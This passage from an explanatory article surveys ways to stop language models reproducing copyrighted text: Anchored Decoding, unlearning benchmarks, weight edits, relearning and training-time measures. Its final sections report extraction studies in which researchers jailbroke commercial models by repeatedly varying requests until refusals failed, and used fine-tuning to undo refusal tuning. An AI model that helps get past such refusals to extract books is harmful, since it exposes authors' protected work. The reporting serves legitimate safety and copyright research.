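For example, the longest run of words shared with the original averaged 10.7 words for Llama 3.1 70B, 3.5 for one setting of Anchored Decoding and 1.7 for TinyComma, the licensed model, whose score serves as the baseline for chance matches. The reduction is therefore (10.7 − 3.5) / (10.7 − 1.7), or 80%. The researchers averaged six such scores and regarded 75% as high protection.

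The table gives each method's best results with at least 75% reduction, for Llama 3.1 70B and TinyComma. Factuality is the share of claims in generated biographies that web searches supported, following FActScore. Fluency is a judge model's score from 1 to 5.

| Method | Factuality | Fluency | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored Decoding | 0.53 | 4.02 | 1.1 times |
| TokenSwap | 0.44 | 3.77 | 1.3 times |
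| R-CAD | 0.37 | 3.38 | 2.0 times |
| MemFree | 0.37 | 3.18 | None |
| CP-Fuse | 0.20 | 3.21 | 1.3 times |
| Licensed model alone | 0.09 | 3.02 | Not applicable |

Llama 3.1 70B on its own scored 0.52 for factuality and 4.04 for fluency, so Anchored Decoding barely reduced quality. It had the highest factuality and fluency of the protective methods in all six pairs, with factuality between 0.48 and 0.56. A system prompt against copying never reached the threshold. The comparison puts CP-Fuse at a disadvantage because it is designed for two models of similar ability and here had to balance a strong one against a very weak one.

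The scores of 0.53 and 4.02 come from a generous budget of 5 nats per token. Over the 200 tokens of a test answer, that adds up to 1,000 nats, which lets probabilities grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰ and so rules out nothing. Even the memorised "dusk" in the worked example would pass unchanged. The evidence for reduced copying at this setting is experimental, and the mathematical guarantee adds no real assurance. The next table shows results for other budgets.

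| Budget per token | Longest copied run, in words | Factuality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 1.6 | 0.10 | 3.14 |
| 0.5 nats | 1.7 | 0.24 | 3.52 |
| 1.5 nats | 1.7 | 0.48 | 3.86 |
| 5 nats | 3.5 | 0.53 | 4.02 |
| 15 nats | 9.9 | 0.54 | 4.02 |

A budget of 1.5 looks like the better choice for a cautious developer. Copying falls by more than 99%, to nearly the licensed model's level, while factuality drops only from 0.52 to 0.48. At the same setting, the combined model solved 48.8% of a set of programming problems, compared with 50.6% for Llama alone and 1.8% for TinyComma.

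### Why most facts survive

Surprisingly, a model with 9% factuality can constrain another without ruining its facts, probably because a fact usually takes only a few tokens. When the main model writes that repairs should last until March, the two models' predictions may differ only on the month, and the budget saved on the easy words covers that difference. Recitation, however, requires the main model to depart from the licensed model's predictions again and again. Consistent with this, the researchers found that large disagreements between the models were more common on protected novels than on biographies or newly written stories.

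With a small budget, the combined output retains errors from the licensed model. Asked for a biography of the South Korean singer IU, TinyComma described a male American singer who belonged to the Black Eyed Peas. With a budget of 0.5 nats per token, the combined output had the right date of birth but still described IU as an American singer born in Los Angeles. At 1 nat per token, it correctly gave her birthplace as Seoul.

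As the budget rose, accuracy recovered quickly for well-known people but slowly for rarely mentioned people, where it levelled off much lower, partly because Llama itself often got facts about them wrong. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a memorised sentence from a rare fact that only the larger model has learned. A more capable licensed model should help, since its predictions would differ from the larger model's less often.

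The main tests measured copying on novels but accuracy on biographies, so they don't show whether the facts in a protected text survive when its wording is suppressed. Wikipedia and its sister projects made up 70% of the text in the last stage of TinyComma's training, which gives it at least some exposure to the lives of famous people. A county engineer named only in one newspaper would be a harder case. In a test on 560 *New York Times* articles, Anchored Decoding again offered the best balance, but the judge compared the general usefulness of the continuations and didn't check individual facts.

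### Cohen's objection

Near access-freeness limits how much a model can reveal in response to one prompt. Cohen (2026) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that this doesn't rule out copying. In Cohen's example, the safe model answers every prompt with a random 0 or 1, and a second model answers prompt 1 with the first bit of its training data, prompt 2 with the second bit, and so on. Each answer diverges from a coin toss by one bit (about 0.69 nats), so the second model satisfies the definition with a very small budget, but a user who sends enough prompts recovers the entire training set.

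Nobody would build an assistant like this, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may give useful protection in many ordinary settings. The gap still matters for Anchored Decoding because its guarantee covers each answer separately, so a user who asks for a chapter in fifty instalments gets a new budget for each one.

Cohen's other proof concerns how Vyas and colleagues combine two models, each trained on half the data. They take the lower of the two probabilities for each output and rescale the results to sum to 1. Suppose a user describes a book's ideas without quoting it. One model has seen the book and always answers with its text, while the other gives that text a probability of 10⁻³⁰. The lower probability is 10⁻³⁰ for the book's text and 0 for everything else, so after rescaling, the combined model always outputs the book's text. This can happen because the method has no fixed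 budget for divergence and permits an enormous amount for that prompt. Anchored Decoding's fixed budget avoids this particular failure.

Katherine Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann also object on legal grounds, arguing that a defendant who copied a work can't escape liability by showing that the same text might have come from somewhere else. Cohen agrees. A model trained on a novel did have access to it, no matter how closely its output resembles that of a model without access. On this view, near access-freeness helps only by making it rare for the model to produce text similar to the novel.

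Cohen proposes to protect "blameless" users instead. The idea comes from clean-room design, in which engineers build a compatible product from a description without seeing the original. A user counts as blameless if their chance of producing something substantially similar to a given work would be at most β with a model trained without that work. The training method must then keep a blameless user's chance of copying any protected work with the real model below a limit κ. The limit covers everything the user does with the model, including sending many prompts.

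One way to meet this standard is differential privacy, a form of training in which adding or removing any one item changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. The training set must also be "golden", meaning that no more than one item in it derives from any protected work. Cohen proves that the guarantee then holds for

κ ≥ (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ

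where N is the number of protected works represented in the data. With ε = 5, N = 200,000 and δ = 0, the factor in front of β is about 30 million. Someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10% risk would need a β of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. (Cohen's own figure for this example is about 10⁻⁶, which seems to leave out the factor e^ε.) Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could achieve between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, so the guarantee is barely within reach even for the toast.

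Cohen thinks building a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and that building one large enough to train a foundation model from scratch is hopeless. The approach therefore suits further training of an existing model on a modest collection. There is also no way to check whether a user is blameless. To settle disputes, Cohen suggests a simpler test in which the provider pays if the copied work appeared too often in the training data.

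### What a developer needs in practice

Anchored Decoding needs both models' token probabilities at every step, so with many commercial models, only the company that runs the model can use it. The two models must also divide text into the same tokens, which is why the researchers trained TinyComma with Llama's vocabulary. For pairs that don't, a second version works with bytes, the units in which computers store characters. In a test with Llama 3.1 70B and TinyComma, the byte version ran about 1.5 times slower than Llama alone and took 3.6 seconds to produce its first byte, almost all of it spent computing the initial deduction.

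The method also depends on the licensed model's training text containing as little protected material as its developers believe. Openly licensed blog posts quote protected novels, and a licensed parody can contain lines from the original. Anchored Decoding can't reduce the risk of copying below that of the licensed model, which may have learned protected passages from such texts.

Nearly all the tests used base models, because the licensed models have no assistant versions. One experiment with the assistant version of Llama 3.1 70B gave a similar balance of copying and quality. But an assistant's habits, such as offering a summary when it declines a request, depart from what a licensed base model would write, so they would probably use up some of the budget.

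The budget also grows with the length of the answer. Suppose k is 1.5 and an assistant writes 100 tokens of introduction to a novel, using 0.5 nats on each. It has saved 100 nats, enough to pass the next 44 memorised tokens unchanged if they use nats at the rate in the worked example. The researchers' copying tests wouldn't reveal this, because they started from the middle of a passage and stopped after 200 tokens. A developer could cap the savings, but that would somewhat reduce quality, since a version that saved nothing gave a worse balance between copying and usefulness.

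## Removing the wording from the model's weights

Anchored Decoding limits what the main model writes but leaves the memorised passages in its weights. It doesn't help developers who fear that a court will treat the weights as a copy, as the Munich court did. It also doesn't help developers who publish the weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the main model without the second model or any filter. Both groups have to change the main model itself, usually through unlearning.

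The developer chooses a forget set of texts to remove from the model and a retain set of other texts on which the model should perform as before. The surest method is to train a new model from scratch without the forget set, but doing this for every request costs far too much. Unlearning methods instead train the existing model a little further to bring it close to the model that retraining would produce.

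### Three ways to push a passage down

Ordinary training raises the probability of each training passage. Gradient ascent does the opposite on the forget set. Its loss is

loss = log π_θ(x)

where π_θ(x), as in the ParaPO formula, is the probability that the model assigns to the passage x. Reducing this loss reduces the probability. But the logarithm has no lower limit, so the training has no natural end. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, point out that gradient ascent keeps pushing about as hard after the model has stopped predicting the passage. They tried it on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model has to forget some of 200 fictional authors. The model's useful abilities soon dropped to zero and it produced gibberish.

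Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

loss = λ log π_θ(x) − log π_θ(r)

Here r is a passage from the retain set, and λ sets the weight given to forgetting. A variant called KL minimisation replaces the second term with the KL divergence between the old and new models on the retain set, to keep the new model's predictions there close to the old model's.

Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, is the approach that Zhang and colleagues propose:

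loss = −(2/β) log σ( −β log [π_θ(x) / π_ref(x)] )

Apart from the factor 2/β, this is the DPO loss from ParaPO without the paraphrase. As before, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The formula makes the push weaken as the passage becomes less likely. If r is now the ratio π_θ(x) / π_ref(x), NPO multiplies the push of gradient ascent by

2rᵝ / (1 + rᵝ)

With β = 0.1, the multiplier starts at 1 and falls to about 0.54 once the passage's log-probability has dropped by 10 nats, and to about 0.01 after a drop of 50. The model therefore degrades much more slowly. With a retain term added, NPO gave reasonable results on TOFU even when the model had to forget half of the authors, whereas earlier methods struggled to make it forget a tenth.

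### Why the facts go too

A passage's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so all three methods push down every token in the passage, including the names, numbers and dates. They push harder on less probable tokens, because the push on a token's score is proportional to 1 minus its probability. Suppose the model has partly memorized the end of the bridge story. After "expects repairs to last", it gives "until" a probability of 0.98, because almost nothing else fits, and then "March" a probability of 0.7. Gradient ascent pushes "March" down 15 times as hard as "until" (0.3 against 0.02). NPO multiplies the push on the whole passage by a single number, so the ratio stays the same.

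The loss also pushes hard against unusual word choices such as "dusk", which is what the developer wants. But it pushes just as hard against surprising facts, and the least predictable words in a news story often state its facts. The same weights also help the model answer a question about when the bridge will reopen, so the damage can spread beyond the original sentence.

Facts also seem easier to disrupt than grammar. In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) blurred a model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words it draws on at each step. The model became much worse at predicting words that carried facts, but only a little worse at predicting grammatical words such as "is" and "the". The researchers used this to train a model that forgets facts but still writes fluently. When they removed 20 of TOFU's 200 authors,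 the forgetting score rose from about 3 to 79 out of 100, while the score for general usefulness fell only from 76 to 74. This method suits erasing information about a person, but a newspaper's copyright calls for nearly the opposite, a model that forgets the reporter's sentences and keeps the information in them.

### When forgetting the facts counts as success

Most unlearning research has the first of those goals. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) sets out six criteria for a successful method. For the text's owner, the model must not be able to reproduce the text or answer questions about it, and must not reveal that it was trained on the text. For the developer, the model must stay useful, and the method must handle large forget sets and a series of separate requests.

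Making a model unable to answer questions about a text is appropriate when a patient wants a medical record removed, but wrong for news. One test question is what position the member of parliament Stuart McDonald has been appointed to, and the unlearning method scores well if the model can no longer answer that he is treasurer of the Scottish National Party. The BBC, which published the article, doesn't own that fact. A developer who only wants to prevent recitation should therefore treat a good score on this test as a bad result.

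The questions about the *Harry Potter* books are harder to interpret. One asks what Aunt Petunia tells her son, and the correct answer is "There's more in the frying pan", a line of Rowling's dialogue. A model that can't answer has lost some of the wording as well as some knowledge of the story.

Lee and colleagues tested eight methods on models with seven billion parameters. Most reduced both recitation and knowledge to some degree. NPO was among the most effective at reducing both, but it sharply reduced the model's usefulness. It also worked poorly with large forget sets and repeated requests, which is a serious weakness for copyright because publishers will request removals at different times.

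In fiction, NPO can also leave behind some of what copyright protects. Scharrenberg and Sun used it on Dutch literature, and exact copies disappeared but some resemblance in style remained. They suggest that the model may have changed how it tells the stories without unlearning them. Stock elements of the genre became somewhat more common in the output, perhaps because the model filled the gaps with them. European law permits proportionate quotation with credit, so they warn that replacing a quotation with a loose imitation may lose that defence and still leave the output too similar to the original.

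### DUSK: the same facts in five documents

A fair test of whether a method can separate facts from wording uses facts that several documents state in different words. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built the DUSK benchmark around such facts. They invented 120 professors and wrote five documents about them, each in its own style: a career timeline, a feature story, an interview, a news report with the key facts first, and a list. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents. The other sixty are split evenly, so each document has 12 who appear nowhere else.

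The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on all five documents and then tried to make it unlearn one. They also trained a second model without that document. The table shows how closely each model's answers matched the correct ones, out of 100. The last column is an average over six general tests.

| Version | Facts only in the removed document | Facts in all five | Facts only in the other four | General tests |
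|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Trained without the document | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| Gradient difference | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 | 39.0 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| NPO with a retain term | 27.1 | 54.4 | 51.1 | 37.8 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |
| TAU | 27.5 | 33.5 | 50.7 | 35.8 |

RMU scrambles the model's internal activity on the forget set. TAU applies gradient ascent to the most strongly memorised passages, then trains a copy of the model on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change from the weights.

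The model that never saw the document scored 98.3 on the shared facts, so a model can know those facts without that document's wording. Of the nine unlearning methods, RMU kept the most shared facts but still lost a quarter of them. TAU, which reduced the overlap in wording most, lost two thirds. Adding ordinary training on the other four documents didn't prevent the loss, even though those documents state every shared fact. Scores on the general tests barely changed, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the loss.

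Jeung and colleagues count it as a success when a model loses facts found only in the removed document. Copyright doesn't require that loss, because it doesn't protect facts, even those that only one newspaper has reported. For a developer removing text for copyright reasons, the ideal score in the first column is therefore 83.8, and every method scores well below that.

The researchers' stopping rule makes the results look somewhat worse than they need to. They continued each method until the score for facts in the other four documents fell below 70, which guaranteed some damage. They also checked the score only after each full pass through the data, and by then several methods had lowered it to nearly 50. That makes the ranking of the methods unreliable, and stopping earlier might have removed much of the wording while preserving more of those facts.

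### CoTaEval: keeping the facts as a goal

CoTaEval (Wei et al., 2024) tests whether a model can stop reproducing protected texts but retain the facts in them, which is the aim that copyright calls for. The models it tested are old and newer methods have appeared since, but it remains one of the few direct comparisons of unlearning with prompts and filters.

The researchers used CNN articles that came with questions and answers, and book chapters that came with summaries. In the memorisation setting, they trained Llama 2 7B on the news articles until it had memorised them. In the retrieval setting, they did no such training and put the protected text in the model's prompt, as a search tool would. They tested books only in the retrieval setting, because asking for a summary requires showing the model the chapter, which makes it impossible to tell whether a match came from memory.

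To measure copying, they gave the model the start of each text and compared its continuation with the original on eight measures, including shared words, edit distance and similarity of meaning. They combined these into a win rate, the chance that a method's output is less similar to the original than that of another random method. To measure knowledge, they scored answers to factual questions by word overlap with the correct answers (F1, from 0 to 100). MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test, and MT-Bench rates the quality of conversation out of 10. These are the results for memorised news.

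| Method | Win rate against copying | Questions on protected articles | Questions on other articles | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 40.5 | 40.6 | 35.3 | 4.7 |
| System prompt | 54.1% | 33.4 | 33.0 | 34.0 | 4.4 |
| Random noise in token scores | 28.9% | 3.3 | 1.8 | 14.7 | 3.0 |
| MemFree | 24.8% | 36.2 | 37.9 | 35.3 | 4.7 |
| R-CAD | 41.7% | 40.5 | 40.6 | 35.3 | 4.7 |
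| Gradient ascent | 30.3% | 26.9 | 25.8 | 27.9 | 3.3 |
| Gradient difference | 64.1% | 16.9 | 16.2 | 15.8 | 1.5 |
| KL minimisation | 61.4% | 16.9 | 15.9 | 17.6 | 1.5 |
| Preference optimisation | 66.2% | 28.3 | 24.7 | 33.1 | 2.4 |

The methods with the best win rates also did heavy damage. Preference optimisation, which is related to DPO but distinct from NPO, lowered the model's score on the protected articles by 30%, and gradient difference lowered it by 58%. Scores on the other articles, which were not meant to be removed, fell at least as far, so the methods were damaging the model as a whole, not just deleting the protected articles' facts along with their sentences. After gradient difference, the model scored 15.8 on MMLU, well below the 25 expected from random guessing on four-choice questions, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer.

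A system prompt came fairly close to the unlearning methods at reducing copying and kept more of the facts, but it still lowered the score by 18% and let some long copies through. R-CAD acts only when its search finds a protected article that matches the request. The factual questions mostly didn't trigger it, so its apparent lack of effect on the score is misleading. When Wei and colleagues made sure that it retrieved the right article, the score on protected articles fell from 40.5 to 5.7, which is strong evidence that R-CAD penalises the correct fact along with the original phrase.

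Two features of the experiment limit what a developer can learn from it today. Forcing the model to memorise the articles had already damaged it, lowering its MMLU score from 48.2 to 35.3. The researchers also had to search many combinations of settings for the unlearning methods, so a developer who searched less thoroughly would probably get worse results. They didn't test NPO, which eliminated book copying in the comparison with ParaPO described earlier. The researchers who ran that comparison didn't report testing whether the model still knew facts from the books.

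### When a search tool supplies the text

Unlearning can't help in the retrieval setting, because a model can copy text from its prompt without having memorised it. To stop that, the developer would have to remove the model's ability to copy, and the assistant then couldn't quote a sentence or correct a user's spelling. R-CAD doesn't work in this setting either, so Wei and colleagues compared only system prompts, MemFree and random noise. The table shows the results for news.

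| Method | Llama 2 7B: win rate | Llama 2 7B: questions | Llama 2 70B: win rate | Llama 2 70B: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 53.9 | 15.9% | 59.5 |
| System prompt | 59.1% | 54.3 | 28.4% | 59.4 |
| MemFree | 45.7% | 47.3 | 62.8% | 51.4 |
| Random noise in token scores | 46.8% | 19.1 | 68.9% | 12.0 |

The system prompt did not reduce factual accuracy, presumably because the model could read the answer in the article. But it reduced copying much less in the larger model than in the smaller one. MemFree worked better on the larger model but lowered the question scores by seven or eight points. On articles outside the blocklist, it lowered them by only about two points, so the filter was probably blocking correct answers because they repeated the article's words, such as names and job titles, which often have no good substitute.

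With books, MemFree beat the system prompt on both models and hardly changed the quality of the summaries. Both methods still occasionally let long copies through.

### Narrower edits

Several newer methods try to change less of the model. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, June 2026) describes a way to edit a handful of neurons for each memorised passage. When a neuron is active, it adds a fixed list of numbers, its output vector, to the model's running calculation, which raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others. Earlier methods switched off neurons that helped to produce a passage, which also removed everything else those neurons did. Output Vector Editing instead adjusts the vector to lower the score of one chosen token while changing the scores of all the others as little as possible.

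The best version of Output Vector Editing makes five changes per passage, at the positions where a small edit should have the most effect. The researchers tested it on 634 passages that the open model OLMo 7B could continue nearly word for word for 20 tokens. After the edits, they tried to recover each passage with 21 outputs from several decoding methods, and 24% were still recoverable. REVS, an earlier editing method, left 32% recoverable and needed about 376 changes. With 20 changes per passage, Output Vector Editing left 2%.

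The edits also disrupt the model's predictions in other sentences that need the same word. The researchers collected contexts in which the original model correctly predicted one of the edited tokens. Five changes disrupted 19% of those predictions, and twenty disrupted 53%, compared with 4% for REVS. The method skips grammatical words and punctuation, so it edits content words, including names and months. An edit that stops the model from writing "March" at the end of the bridge story might also stop it from writing "March" elsewhere.

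The damage also grows with the number of edits. After 50 passages with five changes each, the model had lost about one percentage point on a set of factual questions from Wikidata. After 100 passages, it had lost 15 points on average and become far worse at predicting ordinary text. The order of the edits also had a large effect, and the reason is unclear from the experiment. A hundred 20-token passages total only about 1,500 words, so the method can't yet handle a single book, let alone a newspaper's archive. REVS was also more effective on the three other models the researchers tried.

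Hakimi and colleagues aim only to stop the model from producing a particular continuation, and don't claim to remove the information behind it. This goal is closer to what copyright requires than that of most unlearning methods. But they tested the model's factual knowledge with general questions, and didn't ask about the works whose passages they had edited.

*An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (El Zein, Kumar and Henderson, 2026) leaves the original weights unchanged and inserts a new layer just before the model chooses its next token. During training, the layer adds noise to the information passing through it, and the loss penalises it for passing on too much detail. The researchers hope that this lets general knowledge of language through but blocks the fine detail needed for recitation. For comparison, they also trained an ordinary layer in the same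 place. The table gives the number of overlapping passages that Llama 3.1 8B could reproduce with a probability of at least 0.1%.

| Book | Original model | Ordinary extra layer | Bottleneck layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Animal Farm* | 1,506 | 502 | 106 |
| *The Fellowship of the Ring* | 1,454 | 556 | 48 |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* | 1,485 | 974 | 351 |
| *Crime and Punishment* | 1,432 | 1,219 | 957 |

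Inserting any new layer produced much of the reduction for *Animal Farm*, but the bottleneck clearly added to it. The method needs no list of protected works, so it also can't exempt works that anyone may recite. El Zein and colleagues describe all four books as copyrighted, although Dostoevsky's novel is in the public domain apart from recent translations.

Qwen3 8B's scores on general tests hardly changed. Llama's MMLU score fell from 64.0 to 59.8, but adding an ordinary layer also lowered it to 60.0, so nearly all of the drop came from adding a layer. The bottleneck made both models about 10% slower. Again, nobody asked the models what happens in *Animal Farm*, so the effect on knowledge of the books is unknown. The researchers acknowledge that the memorised text remains in the original weights, and anyone who has those weights can remove the layer.

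The edit by Merullo and colleagues, which removed little-used components of the weights and made the model lose many rare facts, also works without a list of memorised passages. That gave it an advantage over BalancedSubnet, which uses such passages to learn which weights to switch off. Both methods nearly eliminated recitation of web text. Neither had targeted famous historical quotations, but the model could still recite 60% of them after BalancedSubnet and 16% after the edit. Merullo and colleagues regard the lower figure as better, but it is a loss for an assistant that should be able to quote a famous speech, much like the damage that ParaPO did to quotations. The edit also impaired arithmetic. In one example, the model worked through a word problem about sheep exactly as before, but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

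### Text that comes back

A model that has stopped reproducing a text can start again after further training. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, concludes that methods built on gradient ascent often suppress knowledge without erasing it, because the knowledge can reappear after a little more training on related but harmless material. In one experiment in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), training on just five examples from the retain set brought accuracy on the forget set back to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% before any unlearning.

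Harmless training shouldn't teach the missing content to a model that never saw the forget set, so if an unlearned model recovers it after such training, the content was still in its weights. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) frames the problem this way and finds that unlearned models do tend to recover the content. Training on the removed text itself is a weaker test because it would eventually teach the text to any model, but the speed of recovery is still informative. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a planted secret came back within one to three training steps after every kind of edit tested.

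Some unlearning methods, such as JensUn from *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), hold up better when the model is retrained. The researchers had a model unlearn five topics, then retrained it on two of them. Even after 1,000 steps of retraining, it answered only 9 of 60 questions on the other three. These experiments mostly tested knowledge of facts, though, and a developer concerned about copyright doesn't want the model to lose facts permanently. A comparable test for wording would check whether the exact sentences return after retraining.

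Developers keep training their models to update their knowledge or improve their behavior, so an ordinary update could bring back a passage they had removed. They therefore have to repeat the copying tests after every update. With open-weight models, other people do the further training, and the developer can't check the result.

### Preventing memorisation during training

Before training a new model, a developer can try to keep it from memorising the wording. The simplest measure is deduplication, which means finding repeated texts in the training data and keeping one copy of each. This removes the extra copies of the bridge article but keeps other reporters' own accounts of the closure, so in principle it reduces repetition of the wording much more than repetition of the facts.

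El Zein and colleagues note that deduplicating the training data can't fully eliminate memorisation and comes too late for a model that already exists. Famous books are especially difficult because their sentences appear in reviews, essays and fan sites that aren't duplicates of one another.

Goldfish loss changes the training objective so that some tokens don't count:

loss = −(1/m) Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

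Gᵢ is 1 if token i counts towards the loss and 0 if it doesn't, and m is the number of tokens that count. The model reads every token but never learns to predict the ones with a 0, so it has to guess them. Suppose the loss skips every fourth token and the model guesses each skipped one correctly half the time. A 48-token passage has 12 skipped tokens, so even if the model has memorised all the others, it reproduces the passage word for word only about once in 4,000 attempts (0.5¹²). The loss has to skip the same tokens in every copy of a text, because otherwise the model would learn every word from thirty copies.

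This method preserves facts better than unlearning does. The loss may skip "March" in one article, but another reporter's sentence puts the month in a different place, where the loss probably includes it. If a fact appears in only one article, the model has no other article to learn it from. The Apertus results described earlier are encouraging, but Wei and colleagues were more cautious in 2024, noting that although the method had done well on exact matches and ROUGE-L, nobody had yet verified it on their other measures. A model trained on three of every four words could fill in a plausible fourth and still produce something close to the original, as happens with MemFree.

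Some researchers prepare a model for later removals while they train it. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) applies this approach to six million Wikipedia articles, so that a developer could remove any one of them and keep the facts it shares with related articles. As in DUSK, the researchers want the model to lose any fact it learned only from the removed article.

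## Testing the finished system against extraction

A commercial assistant usually combines several of these safeguards, such as refusal tuning, a system prompt and an output filter. Ordinary tests show how the combination handles everyday requests, but some users will try much harder to extract a book's text. If a refusal fails on average once in 5,000 attempts, a test of 300 requests has a 94% chance of missing the weakness, while a program that makes 5,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting past the refusal at least once.

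Some people simply ask for the text, for instance by giving the assistant the first line of a novel and requesting the rest. If that works, the safeguards either don't cover the request or don't detect it. Others disguise the request or keep varying it until one version works, which is called jailbreaking. A business customer can also have the model fine-tuned by uploading example requests and answers, which the company uses to train a private copy. Unlike jailbreaking, fine-tuning changes the model's weights and can undo the refusal tuning.

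### Four commercial models and one Harry Potter book

In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract books from four commercial models. They gave each model the first sentence or two of a book and asked it to continue. If the answer roughly matched the original, they kept asking for more until the model refused or marked the end of the book, or until they reached a limit on requests. In the main tests, they supplied no text from the book after the opening.

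The table shows the results for the first *Harry Potter* book. Near-verbatim recall is the share of the book that a model reproduced in long, nearly exact passages. The cost covers only the requests for more text.

| Model | Jailbreak needed | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
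| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Gemini and Grok complied with the first request. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers had a program submit varied versions of the request until one worked. This took 258 attempts with Claude and 5,179 with GPT-4.1.

GPT-4.1 then refused to continue after the first chapter. Its 4.0% is still about 3,200 words, far more than the two sentences that the rule proposed earlier would allow. The researchers recovered more text in a further experiment, where they started afresh at each chapter and retried after refusals. GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later complied with the same one. The 4.0% therefore measures how well its refusals worked against one procedure, and the model may have memorised much more of the book.

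Most books yielded far less text than *Harry Potter*. The researchers tried eleven books under copyright in the United States, and most runs recovered 10% or less. The main exception was Claude, which also reproduced nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and two public-domain books, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Extraction of *The Duchess War*, a romance novel, failed at the first step with all four models. The researchers had mostly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised heavily, so a typical book would probably yield less.

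GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones*, but the text it wrote in place of the original used the novel's characters and followed some of its events. Ahmed and colleagues saw this in all four models, though they read only a small sample and didn't measure how common it was.

The researchers also warn against using the scores to rank the models, because they adjusted the settings for each model to get as much text as possible, reported the best single run and used a jailbreak on only two of the four. On Gemini, changing the settings alone made a large difference. The results show that extraction was possible with each model, but they don't show that Claude had memorised more than Grok or that GPT-4.1 was safer than Gemini.

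Extraction is an impractical way to pirate a novel. The Claude run cost several times the price of the paperback, and the cheap Gemini run left out nearly a quarter of the book. Cost matters less to an author who wants to prove that a model has memorised a book, because one successful run is enough.

The researchers told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI about the problem on September 9, 2025, and waited 90 days before publishing. The first three acknowledged the report. By the end of November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its app. When the 90 days ended, the procedure still worked on some systems, though the researchers don't say which.

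The results are limited evidence about today's assistants for two reasons. First, the researchers tested the models through APIs, and consumer apps may add a stricter system prompt or other filters. Second, the models are several generations old, and no comparable published test of newer commercial models had been found by early December 2026. Newer models may have better safeguards, but larger models also tend to memorise more, so the old scores could be too high or too low for newer models.

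### What fine-tuning brings back

In March 2026, Liu and colleagues reported what a customer could extract from a model with access to fine-tuning. They fine-tuned models to turn plot summaries into prose in an author's style, a task that a company selling writing software might want. They then gave the models summaries of passages from books left out of the fine-tuning. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors.

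On the five-word coverage measure described earlier, GPT-4o averaged 7.4% before fine-tuning, with no copied run longer than 26 words. After fine-tuning on an author's other books, the three models averaged 35.2% coverage of that author's held-out books. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on Haruki Murakami's novels alone and tested them on books by 32 other authors. Average coverage was 48.5%, and the longest copied run exceeded 460 words.

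The higher average doesn't mean Murakami's novels work better than an author's own. The two tests used different books, and the Murakami test included more bestsellers, such as *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*. Across the study, books with more ratings on Goodreads tended to have higher coverage.

The paper reports that models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, though one result was slightly higher, at 91.9% for GPT-4o and Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*. Longer matches are much better evidence of copying. GPT-4o copied a few famous books extensively, with runs of more than 50 words covering 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% each of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. But in the Murakami test as a whole, such runs made up only 5.6% of the words counted as covered, and for most books the copying consisted largely of short matches.

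A customer could also receive copied text by accident. The fine-tuned models often reproduced a different passage from the one summarised, as in 39.9% of GPT-4o's copied runs longer than 20 words. One passage of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different summaries. A novelist using such a tool to draft a scene might not realise that some of the sentences were another writer's.

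### Public-domain and synthetic controls

Murakami's novels don't contain the text of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, so a model fine-tuned on them must have learned Atwood's wording earlier. To find out what the fine-tuning contributes, Liu and colleagues trained the models on two other kinds of text and tested them on Atwood's novel. Training on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels led to about as much copying as training on Murakami's, while training on simple stories written by a language model led to much less.

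The researchers think fine-tuning reactivates what a model learned in its original training, and does so best with text from that training. Woolf's novels are all over the internet and were almost certainly in the training data, while the synthetic stories probably weren't. The Woolf result also means that a company can't prevent this kind of extraction by checking customers' uploads for copyrighted text, because anyone may use Woolf's novels.

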